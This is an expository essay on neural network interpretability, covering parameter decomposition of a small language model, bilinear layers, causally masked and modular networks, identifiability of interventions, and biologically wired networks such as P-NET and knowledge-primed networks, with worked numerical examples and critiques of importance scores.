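A natural decomposition has three subcomponents, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, the other two subcomponents are multiplied by zero, and we can remove either or both without changing the hidden values. The method looks for subcomponents that can be removed in this way, so that each input needs as few as possible.

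To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the causal importance g of each subcomponent for each input, between 0 and 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays in full, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the network's output the same under this random shrinking. A penalty also pushes the importances towards zero.

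Testing different combinations matters because parts can cancel each other out, as they did in the network that played Space Invaders. If one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3. The random shrinking would reveal the cancellation.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they knew the right answer. With five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten, the subcomponents pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix, and their lengths were correct to within about 1% on average.

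Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 hidden units. The method split its input-hidden weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, but treated the hidden-output weights as a single block. An earlier method had split that block into about 100 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this split to a poorly chosen setting. Their own results also depended on a setting, the strength of the penalty on importance. If the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents shared one function, and if it was too strong, the block broke up. Such errors would be harder to notice in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

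### How faithful is a decomposed language model?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a successor of this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Besides shrinking the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, they searched for the combination of changes to them that would do the most damage.

The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Random shrinking raised this to 2.84, and multiplying each subcomponent by its estimated importance raised it to 2.99. The original model reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so the decomposition misses much of what the model learned later.

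Braun and colleagues' analysis of a single prediction shows why a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents responsible, once without the search for damaging changes and once with it. The table shows the probability of "her" with each resulting set.

| Test | 6 subcomponents, found without the search | 150 subcomponents, found with the search |
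|---|---|---|
| Keeping only this set | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Changing the other subcomponents to do the most damage | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give a convincing but incomplete explanation of why the model predicts "her". Some carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and others detect that a pronoun is likely to follow a verb like this. Together they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because the set leaves out the parts that favour other words. It also leaves out the parts that suppress those words, so the prediction collapses when the parts favouring them are restored. Braun and colleagues believe that many published circuits have the same problem, since researchers usually find them without such a search.

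The larger set is more robust but also incomplete, and Braun and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. The full decomposition's predictions still resembled the model's after 20 steps of the search for damaging changes, but had little in common with them after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every possible change, which leaves open how much robustness is enough.

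They also used their analysis to hand-edit the weights involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as they had expected. Such edits are a useful test of whether an explanation supports correct predictions about a changed network.

The method does not change the original model's abilities, but Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that applying it to large models requires vast amounts of computation. Their version needs less because it decomposes only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. They used it, for example, to extract the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages.

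A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". As of late 2026, however, the 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed as a whole in this way.

### Replacing the activation function with multiplication

A bilinear layer avoids the problem of changing slopes because it has no activation function. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

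y = Σ_j v_j (Σ_i w_ij x_i) (Σ_k u_kj x_k)

Here w_ij and u_kj are the weights of the two sums. Multiplying out the brackets gives

y = Σ_i Σ_k B_ik x_i x_k, with B_ik = Σ_j v_j w_ij u_kj

Like Olden's measure, B sums products of weights over the hidden units. But B describes the layer exactly for every input, because its formula leaves out no slopes.

For example, a unit that computes (x_1 − x_2)(x_1 − x_2) outputs x_1² − 2x_1x_2 + x_2². The two inputs interact because the x_1x_2 term has a nonzero coefficient, −2. If both inputs are 0 or 1, the unit computes their XOR. A unit that computes (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) outputs x_1² − x_2², which has no x_1x_2 term, so the inputs do not interact even though both enter the same unit. With ReLU units, no rule based on the weights alone could make this distinction.

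A layer with 768 inputs has 295,296 such coefficients for each output, too many to read one by one. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce et al., 2024) therefore uses eigenvectors to rewrite the coefficients as a weighted sum of squares. Each square corresponds to one direction in the input and is weighted by a number called its eigenvalue. In the XOR example, the two directions are the difference between the inputs, which has an eigenvalue of 2, and their sum, which has an eigenvalue of 0 and can be ignored. When only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions describe most of what the layer does for that output.

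Pearce and colleagues applied this to image classifiers and small language models. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, so switching to them may reduce performance only slightly. But the method requires bilinear layers, and most existing models use other activation functions.

Stacking layers also makes the formula more complicated. One bilinear layer multiplies two inputs at a time, two layers can multiply four, and ten can multiply 1,024. Attention layers contain nonlinear steps, so even in a transformer with bilinear MLPs, the exact formula covers only one MLP at a time.

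A bilinear layer does not remove superposition either. In the network with three features, the ReLU turned a total of −0.5 into zero when only one feature was active. If we squared the totals instead, the same interference would produce an output of 0.25. We could calculate this error exactly from the weights, but we would still have to work out which coefficients served the task.

### Simple parts do not come with names

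Weight-sparse training limits the number of connections, parameter decomposition limits the number of parts in use at once, and bilinear layers simplify the arithmetic. None of these methods starts from a hypothesis about which quantities determine the answer. Researchers name the parts afterwards according to what seems to activate them.

This can reveal a procedure that nobody expected. Few programmers would judge the depth of a list by averaging brackets over the whole text. A researcher who had reserved a unit for "nesting depth" might not have noticed that its value shrinks as the text gets longer.

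However, a name given to a component afterwards may describe only part of what it does. One of the six subcomponents in the "princess" example responds to female names and sentences about women, but also to other contexts, including scientific ones. The name "femaleness" would fit this sentence but not all the others that the subcomponent responds to.

A simple network may also lack the step that a scientist wants to study. In the drownings example, a sparse network could predict drownings directly from temperature and the number of lifeguards, without any unit that represents the number of swimmers. Pressure towards simplicity may even favour this, since an intermediate variable that does not improve the prediction only adds connections. A researcher who wants the explanation to include the number of swimmers has to specify it beforehand, either in the wiring or by training the network to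 match a stated algorithm.

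## How is a causal decomposition built into a network, and what does the wiring guarantee?

A designer can build a causal decomposition into a network by leaving out every connection that the hypothesis rules out. Training then adjusts only the weights that remain.

### Deleting connections with masks

A mask is a table of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in a layer. The network multiplies every weight by its entry, so a zero removes the connection for good. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, use one mask for each layer. With one hidden layer, the network computes

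h = φ((W ⊙ M)x + b)

y = (V ⊙ N)h + c

W and V contain the input-to-hidden and hidden-to-output weights, M and N are their masks, b and c are the biases, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of the matrix product NM is the number of open paths from one input to one output. The masks follow a causal graph if this number is zero wherever the graph has no arrow and positive wherever it has one.

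In the drownings hypothesis, temperature determines the number of swimmers, which determines drownings together with the number of lifeguards. Suppose the data record all four variables, and a network with three hidden units has to predict swimmers and drownings. The procedure that Chen and colleagues use most first gives each hidden unit the parents of one predicted variable, starting again from the top when it runs out. It then connects each unit to every output that may depend on all of that unit's inputs:

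| Hidden unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | Predicted swimmers |
| 2 | Swimmers, lifeguards | Predicted drownings |
| 3 | Temperature | Predicted swimmers |

No path leads from temperature to predicted drownings. Whatever weights training finds, temperature can affect that prediction only by changing the number of swimmers.

Some masks that follow the same graph are better than others. Suppose one hidden unit received only swimmers and another only lifeguards. The path counts would still have zeros in the right places, but the network would add the two effects. It could not learn that lifeguards matter more on crowded days, although the graph allows this. Chen and colleagues therefore look for masks that keep many connections. An exact search was too slow for more than 20 variables and had no clear advantage over the quick procedure above, which takes almost no time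 even for thousands of variables.

A correct graph can improve predictions when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from a simulated system with 15 variables and scored several models on unseen cases, where lower is better. Adding the graph improved one type of model's score from −1.85 to −4.01 and another's from −3.09 to −3.55, although the 95% confidence intervals for the second type overlapped.

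They also predicted the effects of interventions. In their model, each variable is

x_j = e^(s_j) z_j + t_j

where z_j is random noise and a masked network computes s_j and t_j from the variable's parents. After an intervention on one variable, the model recalculates the variables that depend on it. In simulated linear systems with five and ten variables, the model predicted the results more accurately than CAREFL, an earlier method that lets each variable depend on all the variables before it. However, Chen and colleagues gave their model the true graph, so the comparison does not show how much damage a wrong one would do.

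A mask can be useful without describing causes. For images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues let each pixel depend on a square of nearby pixels and chose the square size that gave the best predictions.

### One module for each step

The masks in the drownings example relied on data about swimmers. If nobody recorded an intermediate variable, a designer can still reserve a place for it by building a small network, or module, for each step and connecting the modules as the graph specifies.

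Suppose the cost of laying a floor is length × width × price per square metre. The data contain these three inputs and the cost, but not the area. A structured network could compute

m = g(length, width)

cost = h(m, price)

where g and h are modules that training adjusts together to predict the cost, and m is a single number. For a floor of 4 by 3 metres at a price of 20, m could be the area, 12, and the cost would be 12 × 20 = 240.

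The wiring guarantees that price cannot affect m, because price is not an input to g. It also guarantees that length and width affect the predicted cost only through m, so two floors with the same m and the same price always get the same prediction. Anyone can check both guarantees by looking at the connections, without running the network. They make part of the explanation faithful to the network, even if the network predicts badly or real costs arise in some other way.

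### Why the intermediate variable need not be the area

Nothing in the wiring requires m to be the area in square metres. The first module can encode the area in another way if the second module decodes it:

| Output of the first module | m for a 4 × 3 floor | Calculation in the second module | Cost at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| area | 12 | m × price | 240 |
| log(area) | 2.48 | e^m × price | 240 |
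| 2 × area + 3 | 27 | (m − 3)/2 × price | 240 |

All three networks predict every cost perfectly, so we cannot tell them apart from the cost data. Someone who assumed m was the area would read 27 square metres in the last row. The first module could even output the negative of the area, and m would then fall as floors got larger.

But if both modules compute continuous functions and predict the cost perfectly for all positive lengths, widths and prices, m must either always rise with area or always fall with it. Floors with different areas need different values of m because they cost different amounts at the same price. Floors with the same area must also share a value. If m differed between a 6 × 2 floor and a 4 × 3 floor, every value in between would have to represent 12 square metres. Slightly larger floors with shapes between these two would have values in the same range, so the network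 would predict too low a cost for them. Together, the wiring and a perfect fit identify the variable, but not its scale or direction.

This argument depends on m being one number. If m were two numbers, the first module could copy length and width into it, and the second could do all the multiplication. Length would still act only through m, but nothing in the network would have to represent the area.

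A designer who has measured some areas can also train m to match them. This fixes m's scale, but m may still carry other information.

### A different graph can fit just as well

Suppose another designer believes that width and price are combined first:

m = g(width, price)

cost = h(length, m)

Here m could be the cost per metre of length. For the same floor, m would be 3 × 20 = 60, and the total would again be 4 × 60 = 240. This network also fits perfectly, because (length × width) × price equals length × (width × price). A third network that combines length and price first fits perfectly too. All three networks make the same prediction for every combination of inputs, so even experiments that vary all three inputs cannot show which graph is right.

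An experiment on the intermediate variable, area, could distinguish the two graphs. If a built-in cupboard covers two square metres of the floor, the area falls to 10 and the cost to 200. We can represent this in the first graph by reducing the area directly, but the second graph has no variable for area.

The graphs are easier to distinguish if price is instead a fixed delivery charge, so that the cost is length × width + price. The first wiring still works, with m as the area. But if m has to combine width and price into one continuous number, the network will get some costs wrong.

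This is because every pair of width and price needs its own value of m, which a continuous function cannot provide. Any two different pairs lead to different costs for at least some lengths. For example, a job with a width of 3 and a price of 20 and a job with a width of 2 and a price of 21 both cost 23 for a length of 1, but they cost 26 and 25 for a length of 2. If width and price change gradually so that they trace a circle and return to where they started, m also returns to its starting value. On the way, it must pass through some values at least twice, so two different pairs share the same m and the network gives them the same cost for every length.

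The slopes of the cost with respect to width and price provide a quick test of whether the two act only through m. If they do, each slope is the input's effect on m multiplied by m's effect on the cost. Dividing one slope by the other cancels m's effect on the cost, so the ratio cannot depend on length. The table applies this test to both formulas.

| Cost | Inputs combined into m | Ratio of their slopes | Does the third input affect the ratio? | Can one number be enough? |
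|---|---|---|---|---|
| length × width × price | length, width | width/length | No | Yes |
| length × width × price | width, price | price/width | No | Yes |
| length × width + price | length, width | width/length | No | Yes |
| length × width + price | width, price | length | Yes | No |

But if m is two numbers wide, the wiring in the last row works perfectly. The first module copies width and price, and the second computes length × width + price. This wiring can compute any function of the three inputs, so its success is not evidence for the graph.

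A good fit supports a graph only if rival graphs would have fitted worse. The width of the bottleneck, meaning the number of values that can pass between modules, is therefore part of the hypothesis. Researchers comparing graphs should use the same width for all of them and keep it as narrow as each hypothesis allows.

Even a bottleneck of one number, m, may carry both width and price. If widths and prices are whole numbers and prices stay below 1,000, m could be 1,000 × width + price. A width of 3 and a price of 20 would give 3,020, from which the second module could recover both. The wiring allows such a code, though training may not produce it.

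The data also need enough variation. If all floors were between 3.9 and 4.1 metres long, a network with the wrong wiring could set m to 4 × width + delivery charge and use it as the cost. For a width of 3 and a delivery charge of 20, the error would be at most 0.3 on a cost of about 32, which might go unnoticed in noisy data.

### Learning the wiring instead of assuming it

A designer who does not know the intermediate steps could try to learn them. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, connect every input to every hidden layer:

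h^(i) = φ([h^(i−1), x] W_i + b_i)

The square brackets mean that layer i receives the previous layer's results and a fresh copy of all the inputs. An input that only matters at a late step can therefore enter at that step, whereas in an ordinary network it would have to pass through all the earlier layers. Young and colleagues designed the network with cancer in mind, because a mutation can disrupt any stage of the signalling inside a cell.

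A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, rather than the extra connections alone, imposes structure by pushing most weights towards zero during training. Young and colleagues interpret the remaining connections as arrows and the hidden units as unobserved causes.

Young and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the identifiable part of the true graph, but only under ten assumptions. One is that any altered hidden structure that still agrees with the data has more connections than the true one. The floor example violates this assumption, because all three wirings have the same number of connections. Another is that the best solution matches the independence relations in the data and has the simplest hidden structure, which assumes much of what one would like to prove. Training may also stop before it reaches the best solution, and they only conjecture that their result holds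 in that case.

For their simulations, they built a graph with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and two hidden layers, and tried to recover seven patterns, each showing which outputs a hidden unit affects. In the individual networks they use as examples, a redundant input network found all seven patterns on data without noise, while an ordinary network with the same penalty found six. On noisy data, the redundant input network found six, plus three or four false ones, while the ordinary network found four, plus three false ones.

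Young and colleagues obtained these patterns by multiplying the weight matrices from each unit to the outputs, as in Olden's measure, so the patterns share its weaknesses. They counted a product as an effect only if it was above a threshold, and chose the threshold that agreed best with the true graph. Researchers studying real cells do not have the true graph, so they could not set the threshold this way.

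### Fitting the data does not settle what interventions do

In the floor example, the competing networks at least predicted the same results for changes to the inputs. When variables in the world influence one another, two networks can match all the observations and still predict different results for the same change to an input.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one module for each variable. Each module receives the variable's parents and some random noise, and two modules share noise if an unobserved cause affects both variables. The paper proves that such networks can represent any system of causal equations if each variable has finitely many possible values. But it also proves that, for almost every such system, some network reproduces the observational data exactly and still predicts the wrong effects of interventions. More observational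 data or a larger network would not solve this.

In an invented example about diet and blood pressure, a quarter of people have an unobserved trait that keeps them from eating many vegetables and usually gives them high blood pressure. Among people who eat many vegetables, 37.5% have high blood pressure. If everyone had to eat many vegetables, the group would also include people with the trait, 75% of whom would have high blood pressure. The overall rate would be 0.75 × 37.5% + 0.25 × 75% = 46.9%.

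Two other graphs can reproduce the same observations:

| Graph | High blood pressure among people observed to eat many vegetables | High blood pressure if everyone had to eat many vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, and an unobserved trait affects both | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Diet affects blood pressure, with no unobserved trait | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 37.5% | 51.6% |

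In the last row, changing people's diets has no effect on blood pressure, so the rate stays at the 51.6% observed in the whole population.

Once we assume a causal graph, we can rule out any network that disagrees with it. If no two variables share an unobserved cause, the graph and the data determine the effect of every intervention, and any network that follows the graph and fits the data perfectly will give the correct effects. If some variables share unobserved causes, the graph and the data determine only certain effects.

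Even the correct graph may not be enough, as the diet example shows. About 44% of people do not eat many vegetables, and the observations do not show what their blood pressure would be if they did. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 65%, depending on how the unobserved trait works. The 46.9% in the table follows from the example's equations, which a researcher would not know.

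To detect such cases, Xia and colleagues train two networks that follow the same graph and fit the same data, but push one towards the smallest possible effect and the other towards the largest. If both give the same value, the graph and the data determine the effect. In tests on eight small graphs, the gap between the two values shrank towards zero for the four where the effect could be determined and stayed large for the other four. With limited data, someone still has to decide how small a gap counts as agreement.

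Such agreement does not show that the graph is correct. If a researcher left the unobserved trait out of the diet example, both networks would give 37.5%.

### Adding connections among the inputs

An ordinary network has no connections among its inputs, so changing one leaves the others the same. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a network can show only direct effects. In its example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role, and status also influences education and job role. Someone checking the network for unfairness may want to know whether status affects the prediction directly or only through the other two.

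Reddy and colleagues therefore add connections among the inputs according to a causal graph. Suppose an input changes from x* to x. Its direct effect is the change in the average prediction while the inputs it influences keep the values they would have under x*. Its indirect effect is the change in the average prediction when the input stays at x* but the inputs it influences take the values they would have under x.

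For example, suppose education is 0.5 × status and predicted income is status + 4 × education. If status rises from 0 to 1, the direct effect is 1, the indirect effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the total effect is 3.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this can fail if the inputs interact. Suppose the predicted income is status × education, and education always equals status. If status rises from 0 to 1, the prediction also rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0, because raising status while education stays at 0 leaves the prediction at 0. The indirect effect is also 0, because raising education while status stays at 0 doesn't change the prediction either.

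Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict the outcome from the recorded inputs, while the connections among the inputs stay fixed. In the second, the network replaces every input that has parents with a value calculated from those parents, and training adjusts all the weights. A penalty keeps the calculated values close to the recorded ones. The method assumes that no unobserved variable affects more than one variable in the graph.

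The evidence for the added connections is modest. In a simulation with three inputs, they reduced the average error in the estimated total effects from 0.08 to 0.06. Most of the gain came from the one input that affected the outcome only through the others. The error for that input fell from 0.08 to 0.04. The method also had the lowest average error on data about car fuel consumption. But the true graph for these data is unknown, so Reddy and colleagues drew one and asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether each arrow was correct. The effects they treated as correct presumably depend on this graph too, so the test can hardly show whether the graph itself is right.

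### Keeping the causal model outside the network

Reddy and colleagues argue that an indirect effect can be determined in a network only if the architecture contains the corresponding connections. A researcher can instead leave the network unchanged and use a separate causal model to calculate how changing one input would affect the others. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses this approach to explain individual predictions.

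They use a definition of "actual cause" by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of input values is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

1. The inputs really have these values, and the network really makes this prediction.
2. Changing these values would change the prediction, possibly while some other inputs stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set would be enough.

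In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. In the causal model, high expenses can lead to a negative cash flow, which normally leads to unsecured exposure if there is no guarantor.

High expenses are an actual cause, because changing them lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if unsecured exposure stays at its actual value. Otherwise, the causal model changes exposure too, and the score remains above the threshold.

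The second result arises because this applicant is an exception to the model's rule, which predicts unsecured exposure where the applicant has none. The model represents exceptions with a hidden factor that reverses the rule, so a positive cash flow would create unsecured exposure. If the hidden factor instead prevented unsecured exposure, changing the cash flow alone would be enough. The explanation thus depends on details of the equations that the graph does not show.

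Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households receiving US food assistance for a benefits check. Using a causal model based on the programme's rules, they found a median of 23 actual causes per selected household, which is still a lot for a caseworker to consider. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model, which they assume is correct. Their method works only with yes-or-no variables, and in simulations it found all the causes within three minutes for up to 28 variables.

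A separate causal model has the advantage of working with an already trained network. But it describes how the inputs depend on one another before they enter the network, and does not reveal the network's own intermediate steps.

### Do the labels do all the work?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that causal models seem easy to understand only because their variables have familiar names. His example is a graph in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. Replacing the names with random strings would not change the model's calculations, but few people could then tell what it was about. With other labels, the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

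According to Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and a label does not do this. He claims that checking whether a variable called "tree" really represents trees is no easier than checking what a neuron represents.

The floor example partly supports him. A designer could label m "area" in either wiring, and neither network's predictions would change. To find out whether the label is right, someone has to look at the values of m. Suppose the first network uses log(area) and the second uses width × price:

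| Length, width, price | Area | m in the first network | m in the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 20 | 12 | 2.48 | 60 |
| 6, 2, 20 | 12 | 2.48 | 40 |
| 4, 3, 30 | 12 | 2.48 | 90 |

The area is the same in every row, but m changes in the second network, so m's label there is wrong. In the first network, m stays the same, as it should, although its scale differs from that of the area. The same test would work for any hidden unit in an ordinary network, and Wentworth is right that labeling a unit does not replace testing it.

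However, the wiring still limits what m can encode when we remove its label. If we rename m "X17" in the first network, price still cannot affect it. Since X17 is also a one-number bottleneck and the network fits perfectly, X17 must encode the area on some scale. A hidden unit in a fully connected network that predicts equally well could represent almost any combination of length, width and price. We therefore need fewer tests for the structured network, although we still have to know what the inputs and the output are.

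The argument is also weaker for variables that appear in the data. In the networks of Xia and colleagues, each module learns to reproduce a recorded variable. If a rain gauge supplied the values for "rain", we can compare the module's output with new readings from the gauge. We cannot do this for an intermediate variable that nobody has measured.

A reply to Wentworth's post objects that the title is too strong, because the size of the models also matters. If a causal model needs five parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the causal model easier to interpret, even without labels. If they needed a trillion and a quadrillion, neither would be easy to interpret. A second reply questions whether causal and other probabilistic models are usually so much smaller than neural networks, arguing that they need far fewer parameters only if people already understand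 the process well or the data are too noisy to support a more complicated model.

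## Do networks wired from biological knowledge give trustworthy explanations?

A pathway is a group of genes and proteins that act together to carry out one process, such as repairing DNA. Public databases list thousands of pathways and the broader processes they belong to. These lists can serve as ready-made causal decompositions, and many research groups have used them to wire neural networks whose hidden units stand for genes, pathways or parts of a cell.

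### From a database to a network

An early example, DCell, published by Ma and colleagues in 2018, predicts how fast yeast cells with different mutations grow. According to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, DCell contains 2,527 subsystems of the cell and is based on 23 million measurements. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* reports that it captured the variation in growth. A related network, DrugCell, predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. *A review of deep learning applications in human genomics* says that one part of DrugCell is organized around 2,086 biological processes from the Gene Ontology database, and an ordinary network handles the drug's chemical structure.

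Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, introduced P-NET, which predicts whether a tumour sample comes from a primary prostate cancer or from one that has spread and resists treatment. They built it in four steps:

1. For each gene, three inputs record whether the tumour has mutated it, has many extra copies of it or has lost it.
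2. One unit per gene combines these three inputs.
3. A mask connects each gene only to the pathways in which the Reactome database lists it.
4. Further masked layers connect each pathway to the broader processes that contain it.

The network has about 71,000 weights. Without the masks, the same units would need more than 270 million.

Every hidden layer in P-NET also makes its own prediction, and the network averages them all. A gene can therefore affect the result without acting through any pathway unit. Unlike the wiring in the floor example, which guaranteed that length and width acted only through m, P-NET's wiring does not guarantee that genes act only through pathways.

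In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) built knowledge-primed neural networks (KPNNs), in which each hidden unit represents a protein, protein complex or protein family. In a cell, a signal travels from a receptor on the surface through signalling proteins to transcription factors, which switch genes on or off. A KPNN runs in the opposite direction, taking measured gene activity as input and working back through transcription factors and signalling proteins to predict the state of the receptor.

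The network's connections run from effects to causes. Changing the value of a transcription factor's unit changes the predicted state of the receptor, but under the hypothesis used to build the network, changing the transcription factor in a cell would not affect the receptor. A high score for such a unit can therefore mean that the protein is a good indicator of the receptor's state, not a cause of it.

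### How accurately they predict

Elmarakeby and colleagues trained and tested P-NET on 1,013 prostate cancers, 333 of them advanced. On unseen cases it reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 83%, compared with about 67% for always answering "primary". On two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary and 80% of the metastatic tumours. It did better than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, but the difference was statistically significant only with up to 500 training samples.

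Fortelny and Bock's first KPNN predicted whether immune cells grown in the laboratory had received a signal through their T cell receptor. With data on 1,735 cells, its median AUC was 0.984. Ordinary networks with the same number of units reached medians between 0.948 and 0.985, depending on the number of layers, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections as the KPNN. The biological wiring therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, but several simpler methods also predicted well on these data.

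### What the laboratory confirmed

P-NET gave high scores to genes with a known role in prostate cancer, such as *AR*, *PTEN* and *TP53*, and to some less expected ones, including *MDM4*. The MDM4 protein can block the tumour-suppressing protein made by *TP53*. Elmarakeby and colleagues found in data from an earlier screen that prostate cancer cells with extra *MDM4* were more resistant to the drug enzalutamide. When they disabled *MDM4* in four cell lines, viability fell by about 50% to 80%. Cells with intact *TP53* were more sensitive to a compound that inhibits MDM4 and the related protein MDM2.

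This is good evidence that *MDM4* matters to these cells, but weaker evidence for P-NET's ranking. The gene-disabling experiment used a fluorescent protein as its comparison, not genes that P-NET had ranked low, and disabling those genes might have had similar effects. Extra copies of *MDM4* were also much more common in the advanced tumours, so simply counting them could have identified the gene. Finally, the experiments tested a gene and not P-NET's pathway units, which are its special promise.

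Fortelny and Bock compared their results with published knowledge and left laboratory tests to future work.

### The scores are importance measures too

People usually interpret these networks by ranking the hidden units, which requires an importance measure for units instead of inputs. Fortelny and Bock compute the prediction once with a unit's output raised by 0.001 and once with it lowered by 0.001, then divide the difference by 0.002 to approximate the slope of the prediction with respect to that unit. They average this slope over the cells and take the absolute value, because the sign of a hidden unit is arbitrary, like that of m in the floor example.

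Opposite signs can cancel in the average, as they can with the slopes of inputs. A unit that outputs 0.9 for every cell can also get a high score, even though it can't help distinguish the cells.

P-NET uses DeepLIFT, which compares the prediction for a patient with the prediction for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of a layer. Elmarakeby and colleagues add up each unit's contributions over all test patients and only then take the absolute value. Consider two units and ten patients:

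| | Contribution for 5 metastatic tumours | Contribution for 5 primary tumours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | +0.4 each | −0.4 each | 0 |
| Unit 2 | +0.1 each | +0.1 each | 1 |

Unit 1 scores zero even though it separates the two groups perfectly, and unit 2 ranks first even though it has the same effect on every patient. Taking absolute values before adding would give unit 1 a score of 4. How often this problem occurs in P-NET depends on the reference input and the data. Olden's measure has the same problem when it adds positive and negative paths.

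*Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* uses a third kind of score, called relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP):

RLIPP = (P_2 − P_1) / P_1

P_2 is the correlation between the true drug response and a prediction made from a subsystem's values. P_1 is the same correlation for the units that feed into the subsystem, averaged if there are several. Suppose a subsystem only adds up four independent inputs with equal variance, and the sum is exactly the drug response. Each input then has a correlation of 0.5 with the response and the sum has a correlation of 1, so RLIPP is 1. With nine such inputs, each correlation would be 1/3 and RLIPP would be 2, twice as high, even though the subsystem still only adds its inputs.

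RLIPP also measures how well a unit's values predict, which need not match how much the rest of the network uses them.

### Redundant units and how to stabilise their scores

Fortelny and Bock found three problems with the scores in simulated networks where they knew which genes carried information. In the first, two hidden units, each representing a protein, received the same informative genes. The network relied more on one unit or the other each time it was trained, and the two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79 across the trained networks. A researcher who trained the network once might have concluded that only one of the two proteins mattered.

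To remedy this, they used dropout, a standard technique that sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step. The network can no longer depend on a single unit, so it learns to use both. The correlation between the two scores rose to 0.99.

The second problem was that a unit connected to one informative gene could score as highly as a unit connected to several. In the simulations, also applying dropout to the inputs solved this, because a unit with several informative genes still works when one is missing.

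On the T cell data, dropping 10% of the units during training raised the median correlation between the scores of separately trained networks from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.982. Dropout changes the network itself, not just how importance is measured, so the more consistent scores may accurately describe the new network. But dropout also forces the network to spread its computation across redundant units, and the scores can't show whether a living cell uses all the routes those units represent.

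### When the wiring decides the ranking

The third problem comes from the databases, which record a great many connections for a few proteins and few for most. A unit with more connections receives more inputs, which tends to raise its score whatever the data contain.

To measure this effect, Fortelny and Bock trained the same network on artificial control inputs, in which every gene predicts the outcome equally well. Any differences between the resulting scores must come from the wiring. They subtracted these control scores from the scores for the real data.

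A small linear network shows what the subtraction does. Unit A sums two inputs, unit B sums eight others, and the output is a multiple of A + B. Each informative input is 1 in one group of patients and 0 in the other. The table gives each unit's contribution to a difference of 1 in the output.

| | Unit A (2 inputs) | Unit B (8 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: two informative inputs for each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
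| Control inputs: all ten inputs informative | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected score | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The correction rightly shows that informative inputs are more concentrated in unit A. But the network trained on the real data uses both units equally, so B's negative score does not mean that B is unimportant to the network. A corrected score measures how far a unit's score exceeds the one expected from the wiring alone.

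This also affected the T cell results. After correction, the highest scores went to several proteins with an established role in T cell signalling, including parts of the NF-κB complex. ZAP70, which sits next to the receptor at the top of the network, was missing from the list because it had the highest possible score on both the real data and the control inputs, so the difference was not significant.

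Fortelny and Bock then shuffled the connections while preserving the number into and out of each unit. The shuffled networks generally predicted less accurately. However, their uncorrected scores favoured known regulators of T cell signalling about as much as the real network's scores did, even when the shuffled networks were trained on the control inputs. One likely reason is that researchers have recorded more connections for the proteins they have studied most. After correction, the real network was among those that favoured known regulators most, and the shuffled networks that matched it had similar wiring.

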